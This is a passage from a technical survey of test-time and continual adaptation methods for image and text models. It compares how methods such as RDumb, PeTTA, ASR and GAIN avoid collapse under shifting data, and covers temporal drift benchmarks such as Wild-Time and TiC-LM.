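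RDumb uses EATA's loss without the penalty and resets every weight to its source value every 1,000 batches. The resets lose little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. In tests on four held-out corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000, so the exact interval hardly mattered as long as it wasn't too short.

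RDumb's reset interval happens to suit CCC, though. A transition between two corruptions on CCC-Medium takes 34 steps on average, which is about 68,000 images at the middle speed. RDumb resets every 64,000 images, or about once per transition.

EATA's weight penalty failed on a vision transformer. EATA scored 44.4% on the 15-corruption sequence, better than the unadapted model's 40.1%, but on CCC-Medium it scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0% and RDumb's 50.2%. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy to 27.8% and then 16.5%. This is odd, because an extremely strong penalty should hold the model at its source weights and give 42.0%. Perhaps a steep penalty makes each gradient step overshoot. RDumb can also do worse than no adaptation. With another transformer, Swin, it scored 8.0% on CCC-Hard, below the unadapted model's 9.3%.

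### Collapse when the data do not change

A model can collapse even if the distribution never changes. Press and colleagues showed this with two Gaussian classes and a network of one normalisation layer and one linear layer. They rotated the data slightly, added noise, and ran Tent on this fixed dataset for 60,000 steps. Accuracy rose and stayed high with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it rose and then collapsed. The noise was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes, and the network could make confident predictions by spreading the points out along the noise direction. Entropy kept falling as the network moved past the accurate solution towards a confident, inaccurate one.

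The weights also kept growing in both this example and a real network. In the real network, the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size is a poor early warning.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed a different mechanism, in which wrong pseudo-labels merge two classes. Their classifier receives single numbers from two Gaussian classes, 0 and 1, whose distributions stay fixed. It stores a centre and a spread for each class and works as follows:

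1. Give each new point the label of the class that makes it more likely.
2. Average the new points labelled 0, and move the stored centre of class 0 a fraction a of the way towards that average.
3. Do the same for class 1 and for the two spreads.

Suppose a share ε of the points labelled 0 really belong to class 1. Their average then lies partway towards class 1, and the stored centre of class 0 follows it. Let D be the distance between the two true centres, and dₜ the expected distance from the stored centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1. If p₀ is the true share of class 0, the theorem gives

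dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ a · p₀ · (D − dₜ₋₁ / (1 − εₜ))

The right-hand side is negative, so the stored centre must move towards class 1, whenever εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁/D.

In the simulation, the true centres are at 0 and 2 and the classes are equally common, so D is 2. If ε stays at 10%, the stored centre of class 0 stops at about 0.2, where dₜ is 1.8. A constant error rate therefore does limited damage. For the centre to reach 0.5, ε has to exceed 25%. This can happen because the boundary between the classes moves with the centre, so more points from class 1 are labelled 0.

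The process ends when every point has the label 0. Half of those points belong to class 1, so ε is 50% and the stored centre is at 1, midway between the true centres. The variance around it has grown from 1 to 2 because the points come from both classes. The simulation ended in this state when Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels at every step. Without the flips, the classifier remained accurate.

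The theorem takes the error rates as given, so it describes how rising errors affect the model but does not prove that they will rise. In the simulation, the flipped labels started the process.

A real network showed the same pattern. After RoTTA had adapted it to the CIFAR-10-C sequence 20 times, the network labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge.

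### Two meanings of collapse

Hoang and colleagues define collapse as this loss of classes, where the probability that the model predicts certain classes falls to zero even though they still occur in the data. Press and colleagues define it as accuracy below that of the unadapted model, which is the definition used elsewhere in this section.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a model is 18% accurate on 1,000 equally common classes before adaptation. After adaptation, it never predicts half of them but is 50% accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 25%. It has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

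Adaptation can also lower accuracy on a single mild shift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested three methods on 75 combinations of corruption and severity from CIFAR-10-C, starting each time from a fresh source model. Each method did worse than the unadapted model on six or seven combinations, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the source model already handled well. One of the methods, re-estimating the batch statistics, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the mildest brightness change. Resetting the model would not have helped in that case, because nothing had accumulated.

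### PeTTA and recurring streams

Hoang and colleagues' own method, PeTTA, slows adaptation when the model seems to be moving too far from its source. For each class it keeps a running average μ̂ of the features of images with that predicted label. It compares this with the class's source average μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

γ = 1 − exp(−(μ̂ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ₀))

γ is 0 when the averages match and approaches 1 as they move apart. PeTTA averages γ over the classes predicted in the current batch, which gives γ̄, and uses it to set two quantities:

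λₜ = γ̄ · λ₀, aₜ = (1 − γ̄) · a₀

λₜ is the strength of a penalty for leaving the source weights, and aₜ is the rate at which an averaged teacher follows the student. If γ̄ is 0.9, the penalty is at 90% of its maximum and the teacher moves at a tenth of its normal speed. PeTTA also adds an "anchor loss", which penalises the student when its predicted probabilities differ from those of the unadapted model. It takes its class-balanced memory from RoTTA, and it needs feature statistics from the source data.

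γ rises when the model changes, but it can also rise when the data change. Hoang and colleagues assume that adaptation brings the features of each new domain back to where the source features were. If it does not, a healthy model facing unfamiliar data will have a high γ too, and PeTTA will slow down just when the model needs to adapt.

The test for gradual decline repeated the same corruptions 20 times, with a few classes dominating each batch. Because the domains are the same in every round, rising error suggests that the model itself is getting worse. The table shows percent error on ImageNet-C. TRIBE trains with the source model as a third network alongside the teacher and student, while ROID continually blends source weights into the adapted weights.

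| Method | First visit | Tenth visit | Twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 60.4 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, TRIBE had a lower average error than PeTTA over 20 visits (17.5% against 22.8%). TRIBE's instability became clear only when the researchers extended the stream to 40 visits.

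Most of PeTTA's benefit comes from the anchor loss. On ImageNet-C, average error was 93.4% without the penalty or the anchor loss, 75.7% with the adaptive penalty and teacher speed but no anchor loss, 68.1% with the anchor loss alone, and 60.5% with the full method.

Other groups have not reproduced PeTTA's lead over RDumb on CCC. Hoang and colleagues report error rates equivalent to about 36% accuracy for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, PeTTA scored 13.4%, below the unadapted model, and RDumb scored 37.0%. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) obtained 22.6% for PeTTA and 39.4% for RDumb on CCC-Medium. Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas the original resets after every 1,000 batches. If they ran it that way, the model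 had only about 16 batches between resets, too few to get near its peak accuracy.

### What an averaged teacher remembers

CoTTA and RoTTA rely on an averaged teacher to absorb bad updates. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* explains why this only delays the problem. If β is the averaging factor, θ₀ the source weights and θᵢ the student's weights after update i, then the teacher after n updates is

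θ′ₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) · Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱθᵢ

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. With β = 0.999, the source's share halves about every 693 updates. A CCC run has about 117,000 updates with batches of 64, so the source disappears from the average early on. The teacher then consists entirely of past students, which learned from earlier versions of the teacher. Mistakes can therefore pass from teacher to student and back again.

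The paper's remedy is to set β to 1, so the teacher keeps its source weights permanently and only the student learns. The student makes the final predictions. The fixed teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not grow as the student changes.

The researchers compared the two kinds of teacher using one training loss at a time and no other safeguards. The consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on altered copies of the images. The contrastive loss makes the features of two altered copies of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. The table shows accuracy in percent.

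| Method | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The fixed teacher prevented collapse with both losses. With the consistency loss, the student performed almost exactly as well as using batch statistics alone, without training. With the contrastive loss, it gained about five points over batch statistics alone on the two long tests.

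Adding a fixed teacher to complete methods also had mixed results. It raised CoTTA's accuracy from 8.3% to 26.3% on CCC-Medium, but lowered it from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence, where the original CoTTA was the best method tested. All four methods the researchers modified scored below plain batch statistics and well below RDumb on CCC-Medium. A fixed-teacher method had the highest accuracy on repeated sequences from CIFAR-10-C and from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings.

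One compromise is to let the teacher learn during the first pass and then freeze it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0%, but on DomainNet it was seven points worse than freezing the teacher from the start. Freezing the teacher after the first pass preserves any mistakes it has learned by then.

The problem also occurs outside classification and when changes are gradual. In simulated driving scenes that faded from day to night 20 times, CoTTA scored an average of 50.9 for marking objects, while the unadapted model scored 58.4. With a fixed teacher, CoTTA scored 60.8.

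### Choosing when and what to reset

RDumb discards useful learning at every reset, even when nothing is wrong. Lim and colleagues instead reset only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and usually reset only some of its layers. Their method, called ASR, has four steps for each batch:

1. Average the model's raw class scores over the batch and convert them into probabilities p.
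2. Calculate the concentration C = Σ p_c log p_c. This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises towards zero as one class takes over.
3. If C is above its own running average, reset the last layers of the network. The further above it is, the more layers return to their source weights.
4. After a reset, pull the most important weights towards a stored average of their earlier adapted values.

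The reset starts at the output because earlier research found that wrong labels damage the last layers first. The table shows accuracy (%) on CCC after Lim and colleagues added each kind of reset to two existing methods.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| … with RDumb's resets | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
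| … with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| … with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| … with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR gained about two or three points over periodic resets on the easier levels and about seven on CCC-Hard. Its timing and its partial resets both contributed. With ROID as the base, average accuracy over the three levels was 38.3%. Resetting at fixed intervals lowered it to 35.9%, and resetting the whole network each time lowered it to 35.4%. When the length of each corruption varied at random, periodic resets made ROID slightly worse on the hard level, while ASR still improved it by five points.

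These comparisons probably favour ASR somewhat, because Lim and colleagues chose its settings on a held-out part of CCC-Hard. ReservoirTTA, a competing add-on, scored slightly higher than ASR on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium when each was combined with EATA.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions changes suddenly. On nine CCC-Medium streams of one million images each, it averaged 44.2% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The gain was almost six points when the corruptions changed fastest and half a point when they changed slowest. Moving the weights only partway back to the source gave 41.7%, about the same as RDumb. The study is small, its text overstates the gain shown in its results table, and its streams are much shorter than the original 7.5 million images.

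Neither trigger reliably distinguishes a damaged model from changed data. Entropy can jump when fog turns to snow, even if the model is undamaged. Predictions can concentrate on one class because the model has collapsed or because a car has joined a motorway. Lim and colleagues accept some unnecessary resets, and in one test, resetting more often improved accuracy.

Running the unadapted model alongside the adapted one gives a partial check. Its weights never change, so a lasting shift in its predictions has to come from the inputs. If its predictions remain steady while the adapted model's grow more concentrated, the cause is more likely the adapted model than the inputs. Lim and colleagues compare the two models but treat disagreement as a measure of how far the data are from the source, although disagreement also grows when the adapted model deteriorates. Statistical alarms address the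 next step, which is deciding from unlabelled data whether a change is harmful.

### Correcting predictions instead of weights

A system can also leave the network unchanged and adapt only its predictions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, GAIN, in *Not Every Correction Helps*. The frozen network produces a list of features and a set of class probabilities, s, for each image. GAIN stores a centre for each class in feature space, starting from the source classifier's weights, and updates it as images arrive. It then uses an image's distances to these centres to compute a second set of probabilities, q, which reflects recent target images.

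GAIN then decides how far to move from s towards q:

p_c ∝ s_c^(1−λ) · q_c^λ

With λ = 0 it keeps the source prediction, and with λ = 1 it adopts the correction completely. To choose λ, it calculates a third set of probabilities, q̄, that allows for uncertainty in the class centres. The estimated benefit of the full correction is

G = KL(q̄ ‖ s) − KL(q̄ ‖ q)

where KL measures how badly the second set of probabilities fits the first. G is positive if q fits q̄ better than s does, and GAIN picks the λ with the greatest expected improvement under q̄. The final prediction then updates the centres.

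On the ImageNet-C sequence with a vision transformer, GAIN was 61.9% accurate, compared with 44.2% for the unadapted model. Always applying the full correction gave 58.6%, and always applying half of it gave 59.7%. Over ten repetitions of the sequence, GAIN's accuracy rose slightly, to about 62.5%. GAIN also ran 16 times as fast as CoTTA because it needs no gradients.

Freezing the network stops its weights from drifting, but the stored centres can still drift. GAIN has no true labels, so it estimates the benefit of a correction from its own model of the target, and a wrong prediction can shift a centre. The source initially counts as only three observations per class, so its influence fades as reliable images accumulate. Images count for more when the source model supports their final label, but their influence never declines with age. This suits a stream that keeps returning to the same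 15 corruptions. In a stream that moves steadily away, the centres would lag behind the data for the same reason that an overlong window does in Helmbold and Long's analysis. Zhang and colleagues' main results do not include CCC, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those for resets.

### How long a test has to be

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha reported that they had also tested for collapse and found none. They ran Tent, EATA and batch-statistics adaptation on six severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions for 256 batches without a reset. Two of the corruptions appeared twice, with 160 other batches in between. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second time on Gaussian noise, and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur. EATA and batch-statistics adaptation had the same accuracy both times.

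This does not contradict the evidence of collapse, because the stream was only 256 batches long. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* tested Tent with the same optimiser, learning rate and type of network, but with batches of 64 images instead of 200. Tent's accuracy averaged 77.8% over one pass through the 15 corruptions, which takes about 2,300 batches, about nine times as many as in the shorter test. Over 20 passes it averaged 20.1%, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. Guha Majumdar and Saha list stream length among their study's limitations.

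Another problem with the EATA result is that the study used a similarity threshold of 0.05, which suits the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, which has ten. EATA doesn't update on an input if the similarity between its prediction and the average of recent predictions exceeds this threshold. If recent predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 to their average, so EATA skips that input. EATA therefore probably made almost no weight updates, which would explain why its accuracy was on average within 0.1 points of batch-statistics adaptation and would have given it little opportunity to collapse.

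The length of a run alone does not determine whether a model collapses. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images, over 30 times as many as in the 20 passes above, without collapse. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. When *Rethinking* raised CoTTA's learning rate tenfold on repeated CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy fell from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the level of guessing. A stable result therefore applies only to the settings and number of updates tested, and a test of a few hundred updates is little evidence that a model will remain stable for a million.

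### What an anchor costs far from the source

Resets, fixed teachers and weight penalties all pull the adapting model back toward the source model. CCC favours them, as the 15-corruption sequence does, because its stream is long but never moves steadily away from the source.

Results on CCC-Hard suggest that full resets help less when the target is further from the source. In Press and colleagues' results, RDumb beat batch statistics by 11 points on CCC-Medium but by less than three on CCC-Hard. Each full reset on CCC-Hard returns the network to a model that is almost always wrong, and it has to relearn everything. Lim and colleagues saw a similar problem when they repeated four corruptions on which the unadapted model averaged only 3.1% accuracy. With full resets, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the twentieth. With ASR, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

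However, a source model with low accuracy can still be useful. On images with severely altered contrast, the unadapted transformer in Zhang and colleagues' tests was 8.6% accurate, while GAIN reached 61.9% using features from the same frozen network. The features still separated the classes, but the original classifier could no longer classify them correctly.

The rotating clusters are a harder case. A model that has followed them without an anchor still has 100% accuracy at step 40, but if it resets then, its accuracy drops to zero. Further self-training cannot repair this, because the clusters are well separated and the model labels both wrongly with high confidence.

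After a full reset, the model has to adapt from the source to the current target in one step, as in static transfer. On Kumar and colleagues' rotated digits, adapting in one step barely improved on the unadapted model. Resets are therefore a good choice when the target keeps returning close to the source, as weather and lighting often do. If the target moves away permanently, the model that resets restore has to be updated too. A later version could replace it, but without some fresh labels nobody can check that the later version is better.

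## 2021–2026: tests on data that changed over the years

Fashion, medicine and the news may never return to an earlier state the way weather and lighting do. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on earlier years of real data and tested them on later years to measure how much accuracy they lost as the data changed.

### Six tasks sorted by date

Wild-Time has five datasets:

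- Yearbook: American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, labelled by gender (Kumar and colleagues' Portraits test drew on the same collection)
- FMoW-Time: satellite images from 2002 to 2017, labelled with 62 kinds of land use
- MIMIC-IV: hospital records from 2008 to 2019, with two tasks, predicting whether a patient will be back within 15 days and whether the patient will die in hospital
- HuffPost: news headlines from 2012 to 2018 in 11 categories
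- arXiv: titles of research papers from 2007 to 2022 in 172 subject categories

The benchmark has two protocols. In the fixed split, a model trains on all data up to one date and is then tested on all later data without updates. In the streaming protocol, the model updates at every time stamp and is tested on data from the next few.

The table gives results for the fixed split. Scores are percent accuracy, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The first two columns show ordinary training on all past data pooled together.

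| Task | Past data | Future data | Best of 13 methods on future data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. The drops also vary widely. Scores fell by 18 points on Yearbook and four on the satellite images, but the Yearbook test data extend more than 40 years past the training data, compared with two years for the satellite images.

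Accuracy declined over time on the satellite images and hospital records, but on Yearbook, models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. The later portraits were further from the training years but apparently looked more like the training portraits.

The 13 methods included ordinary training, continual learning, and methods that look for features whose meaning stays the same over time. No method was reliably better than ordinary training. EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, came first on paper titles and hospital readmissions, but scored 10 points below ordinary training on the satellite images and 11 below on predicting deaths. Some of the apparent gains may also be due to chance, since the standard deviation for ordinary training across three runs was six points on Yearbook and nine on predicting deaths.

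All 13 methods learn only from labelled past data, so these results don't show whether updating on unlabelled future inputs would help. Gradual self-training helped in Kumar and colleagues' test on portraits, but it stopped helping when they extended the stream by several thousand images.

### Retraining on everything or updating year by year

Later researchers reduced the error partly by starting from better models. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the same Yearbook split with two versions of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. With ordinary training, the error was 13.8% for the smaller version and 12.5% for the larger, compared with 20.5% for the small network in the 2022 results. On headlines, replacing a 66-million-parameter language model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 cut the error from 29.2% to 19.3%. But Llama 3 came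 out in 2024 and the test headlines date from 2016 to 2018, so its training data probably covered many of the events.

The way a model trains on past data also affects its accuracy. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports results for training on all past periods together and for training on each period in turn, without returning to earlier ones. The table shows average accuracy on future periods in percent. CLEAR-100 is a set of dated photographs in 100 classes.

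| Dataset | All periods pooled | One period after another |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| HuffPost | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| arXiv | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| FMoW-Time | 59.8 | 54.0 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 55.7 |

The Yearbook scores are higher than Wild-Time's because these models also trained on portraits from the 1970s and 1980s. The results fit the trade-off that Helmbold and Long described in the 1990s. Old portraits are outdated enough to do harm, but old satellite images are still useful, and a model trained in sequence partly forgets them.

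The two approaches took about the same total training time, just over two hours per dataset on average. But when new data arrive, sequential training needs only the data from the new period, while pooled training has to start over.

### Forecasting the drift

Both approaches assume that the next period will resemble the past or the present. If a labelled history shows a steady trend, a learner can try to forecast how it will continue. On the evenly filled circle, labels from steps 0 to 20 show that the true line turns by 3 degrees a step. A learner could extend this rotation to step 21 and beyond without new labels and make no mistakes, which no method that relies on unlabelled inputs can do.

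The forecast is accurate only while the trend continues. If the line stops at step 20, the forecasting learner misclassifies k/60 of the inputs after k more steps, the same error that a learner with no updates would have if the line kept moving. If the line turns back at the same speed, the forecasting learner's error grows twice as fast.

Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, forecast the weights of the whole model. Their method, DRAIN, uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order, to generate the next set of weights from the earlier ones. This scales poorly to large models. When Cai and colleagues applied DRAIN to a language-model add-on with 225,000 trainable weights, the forecasting network brought the total to 115 million.

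### Evolving standardisation, step by step

Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift*, forecast much less: only the mean and spread of each feature. Their method, EvoS, receives labelled domains one at a time and doesn't keep old examples. An encoder turns each input into features f. For each feature, EvoS stores the mean μ and the logarithm a of the standard deviation in every past domain. At domain t, it works as follows:

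1. Predict the new values μ̂ₜ and âₜ from the stored ones. The predictor uses attention, which learns how much each item in a sequence should count. Separate modules look at windows of one, two and three domains, and EvoS averages their predictions.
2. Standardise the features of the new domain: z = (f − μ̂ₜ) / exp(âₜ).
3. Train the encoder and one shared classifier on z, using the true labels.
4. Train the predictor to bring the mean of z close to 0 and its variance close to 1. This happens only if the predicted mean and spread match the real ones.
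5. Store μ̂ₜ and âₜ for the next prediction.

The first two domains have too little history, so EvoS learns their values directly. It also adds a loss that keeps the predictions consistent within each window, and an adversarial loss that aligns current features with artificial ones drawn from the stored means and spreads of past domains.

After training on T domains, EvoS predicts the feature statistics for domain T + 1, stores them, uses them to predict those for T + 2, and so on. Re-estimating batch statistics at test time has a similar effect on the features, but it requires a batch from the new domain, while EvoS can forecast before any such data exist.

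Suppose one feature has averaged 2, 4, 6 and 8 in four successive domains. Positive examples are always one unit above the average and negative examples one unit below. In the next domain the average is 10, so positives are at 11 and negatives at 9. A classifier that subtracts the previous average, 8, gets 3 and 1 and labels everything positive. A classifier that has learned the trend subtracts 10, gets 1 and −1, and makes no mistakes.

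If the drift stops and the average stays at 8, subtracting the forecast of 10 turns the positives into −1 and the negatives into −3, so the classifier labels everything negative. With the old average of 8, it would have labeled everything correctly. The next domain's forecast builds on the wrong forecast, so the error can grow.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, EvoS beat a model simply fine-tuned on each period in turn, by 0.8 points on Yearbook, 0.7 on the satellite images, 0.4 on headlines and 0.7 on paper titles. The forecast may not explain all of the gain, since EvoS without the adversarial loss scored 94.3% on Yearbook, below the fine-tuned model's 94.7%. On the satellite images, a model trained on all periods together beat EvoS by five points.

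### When extrapolation fails

Forecasting works very well if the drift has the form that the method assumes. Cai and colleagues' own method, LoTiC, adds a correction to a pretrained model's weights:

W(t) = W_pre + B · F(t) · A, where F(t) = exp(tM)

After training, the matrices A, B and M stay fixed, and only the small matrix F(t) changes with time. Cai and colleagues trained three language models on 15 domains, each containing two crescent-shaped clusters of points rotated 18 degrees further than in the previous domain. They tested the models on the next five rotations. LoTiC's error was between 0.6% and 2.4%, while no other method got below 11.8%. This test suits LoTiC unusually well, because a matrix of the form exp(tM) can represent rotation at a constant speed.

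The gains on real data were smaller. The table compares error in percent on future data.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning in sequence | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, smaller DINOv2 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Yearbook, larger DINOv2 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 6.1 |
| Headlines, Llama 3 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Paper titles, Llama 3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.6 |

The Yearbook results are the best evidence so far that extrapolation can help with natural drift, but they depend on choosing the right form for F(t). When Cai and colleagues generated F(t) with a recurrent network instead, the smaller model's error was 12.9%, worse than with fine-tuning in sequence.

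Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested simpler forecasts on language modelling, news summarisation and four of the Wild-Time datasets. One of them extends the latest change in the weights θ in a straight line:

θ̃ = θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

They also tried averaging past models and shrinking the latest model's weights towards zero. They chose α using only past data, as a real user would have to. No method consistently beat the latest model, and the straight-line forecast always did worse than it.

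To find out why, Madaan and colleagues chose α for the summarisation task using future data. The best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning the model should have moved back towards its earlier weights. One difficulty is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so a change in the weights may not reflect any change in the world. Starting each month's training from the previous month's weights keeps successive models close together. This improved all the methods, but extrapolation still performed worse than the latest model.

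Madaan and colleagues did not test forecasting networks such as DRAIN, which they considered impractical at this scale. Liu and colleagues compared two earlier methods that model drift, GI and LSSAE, with ordinary pooled training. On Yearbook, GI scored 96.4%, against 88.5% for pooled training. On the satellite images, GI scored 50.8% and LSSAE 48.7%, against 59.8% for pooled training. GI was at a disadvantage on the satellite images because the researchers had to leave out its resource-intensive fine-tuning stage, while LSSAE ran in full.

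TEA, a method by Liu and colleagues, is more conservative because its final model always lies between past models. It fine-tunes a copy of one base model for each past period, forecasts the direction in which the weights are moving, and averages the copies, counting those nearest the forecast more heavily. TEA scored 96.0% on Yearbook and 62.5% on the satellite images, with only a third more computation than ordinary training.

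When the training periods were shuffled, which removes any trend TEA could follow, its accuracy fell only to 95.5% on Yearbook and 60.9% on the satellite images. Nearly all of TEA's advantage over pooled training on Yearbook therefore comes from fine-tuning and averaging, which don't involve predicting the future. On the satellite images, TEA's advantage is much smaller, and more than half of it comes from the order of the periods.

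### How language models age

Language models are easier to update because they learn to predict the next word, which ordinary text already supplies. Training on new text therefore doesn't teach the model its own mistakes, as training on pseudo-labels would. The main risk is that the model forgets what it learned earlier.

The usual measure of error is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Madaan and colleagues trained one model on news from January 2012 and never updated it. On news from later months, its perplexity was up to about 30% higher than that of a model they updated every month.

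Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, studied ageing on a much larger scale. They used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Their reference was a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots. They compared it with a model that trained on one snapshot after another, testing every version on the months that came after it. On average, the perplexity of these outdated versions was higher than the reference by:

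- 19% on the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library first released in 2016
- 15% on programming answers from Stack Overflow
- 10% on news sites
- 1% on answers to mathematics questions

Giving a language model a single expiry date therefore makes little sense, because the same model can be badly out of date on a new software library and almost current on mathematics.

### Monthly updates compared with retraining

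Li and colleagues then compared continual training of a 3-billion-parameter model with training a new one from scratch every two years. The continual model trained on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first snapshot, then on about 3 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion. The seven models trained from scratch between 2013 and 2024 used 1.16 trillion tokens altogether, 2.6 times as many.

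They tried several ways to limit forgetting:

- Learning-rate schedules control how far each update moves the weights. The basic schedule raises the rate at the start of each month and then lowers it again. A modified version also lowers the monthly peak as the years pass.
- Replay was most useful when half of each month's tokens were new and the other half came evenly from all the earlier months.
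- Penalties such as EWC discourage the model from moving away from its previous version.

The table shows perplexity relative to the reference model, so lower is better. The middle column combines half replay with the modified schedule. Except in the second row, the scores are for text from the same period as the latest update, and the retrained models can be up to two years out of date.

| Test | New data only | Half replay | Retrained every two years |
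|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current month | −1.1% | +1.6% | +3.8% |
| Web pages, all earlier months | +8.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| Stack Overflow | +4.6% | +7.7% | +5.8% |
| Mathematics answers | +3.0% | −1.9% | −2.8% |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3% | +4.0% | +0.8% |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2% | +7.3% | +5.9% |

On general web pages, replay almost eliminated forgetting, and the continual model matched or beat the retrained series. EWC helped much less, leaving perplexity on earlier months almost 6% above the reference.

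No single mixture of old and new data was best for every subject. Replay helped on mathematics and on NumPy, an older software library, but hurt on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Most of the replayed pages about programming predate PyTorch or describe older practice. Replaying all the months equally, including the current one, worked well for mathematics but was even worse for PyTorch than half replay, because each new month made up a smaller share of the training data than the one before.

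The retrained models still did slightly better on 22 general tests of knowledge and language. They averaged 50.6%, compared with 50.1% for half replay with the basic schedule and 49.3% for the continual model in the middle column.

Continual training used less computation than retraining only because retraining meant starting again seven times. The last retrained model used only about 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual model. When Li and colleagues limited the continual model to 220 billion tokens in total, it did not fully match models freshly trained on the same amount of data. Training from scratch may therefore be the better choice for someone who needs a single up-to-date model, while continual training makes more sense for someone who needs a current model every month for years.

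TiC-LM compares only training methods. A deployed system can also search for recent documents and give them to the model with the question, which supplies new facts without changing any weights. The benchmark does not test how much training this could replace.

### Adapting to text without labels

A model that answers questions or sorts reviews needs labels that ordinary text doesn't contain. Without them, it faces the same problem as image classifiers that adapt during use. Liu, Tian and colleagues (*CTTA-T*, 2025) tested whether the methods developed for those classifiers work on text. They started with a model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages and gave it streams of 7 or 11 unlabelled tasks in different orders. Some questions contained typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, some were in Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, and others came from different question collections.

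The table shows how often the model's answer matched the correct one exactly, averaged over six streams. SAR updates the model only on confident predictions and looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect.

| Method | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Unadapted | 54.2 |
| Tent | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 39.1 |
| SAR | 52.1 |
| CTTA-T without restoration | 47.6 |
| CTTA-T | 55.9 |

All six existing methods in the test did worse than the model without adaptation. The order of the tasks also had a large effect. Tent scored 38.3% on one stream and 8.3% on another.

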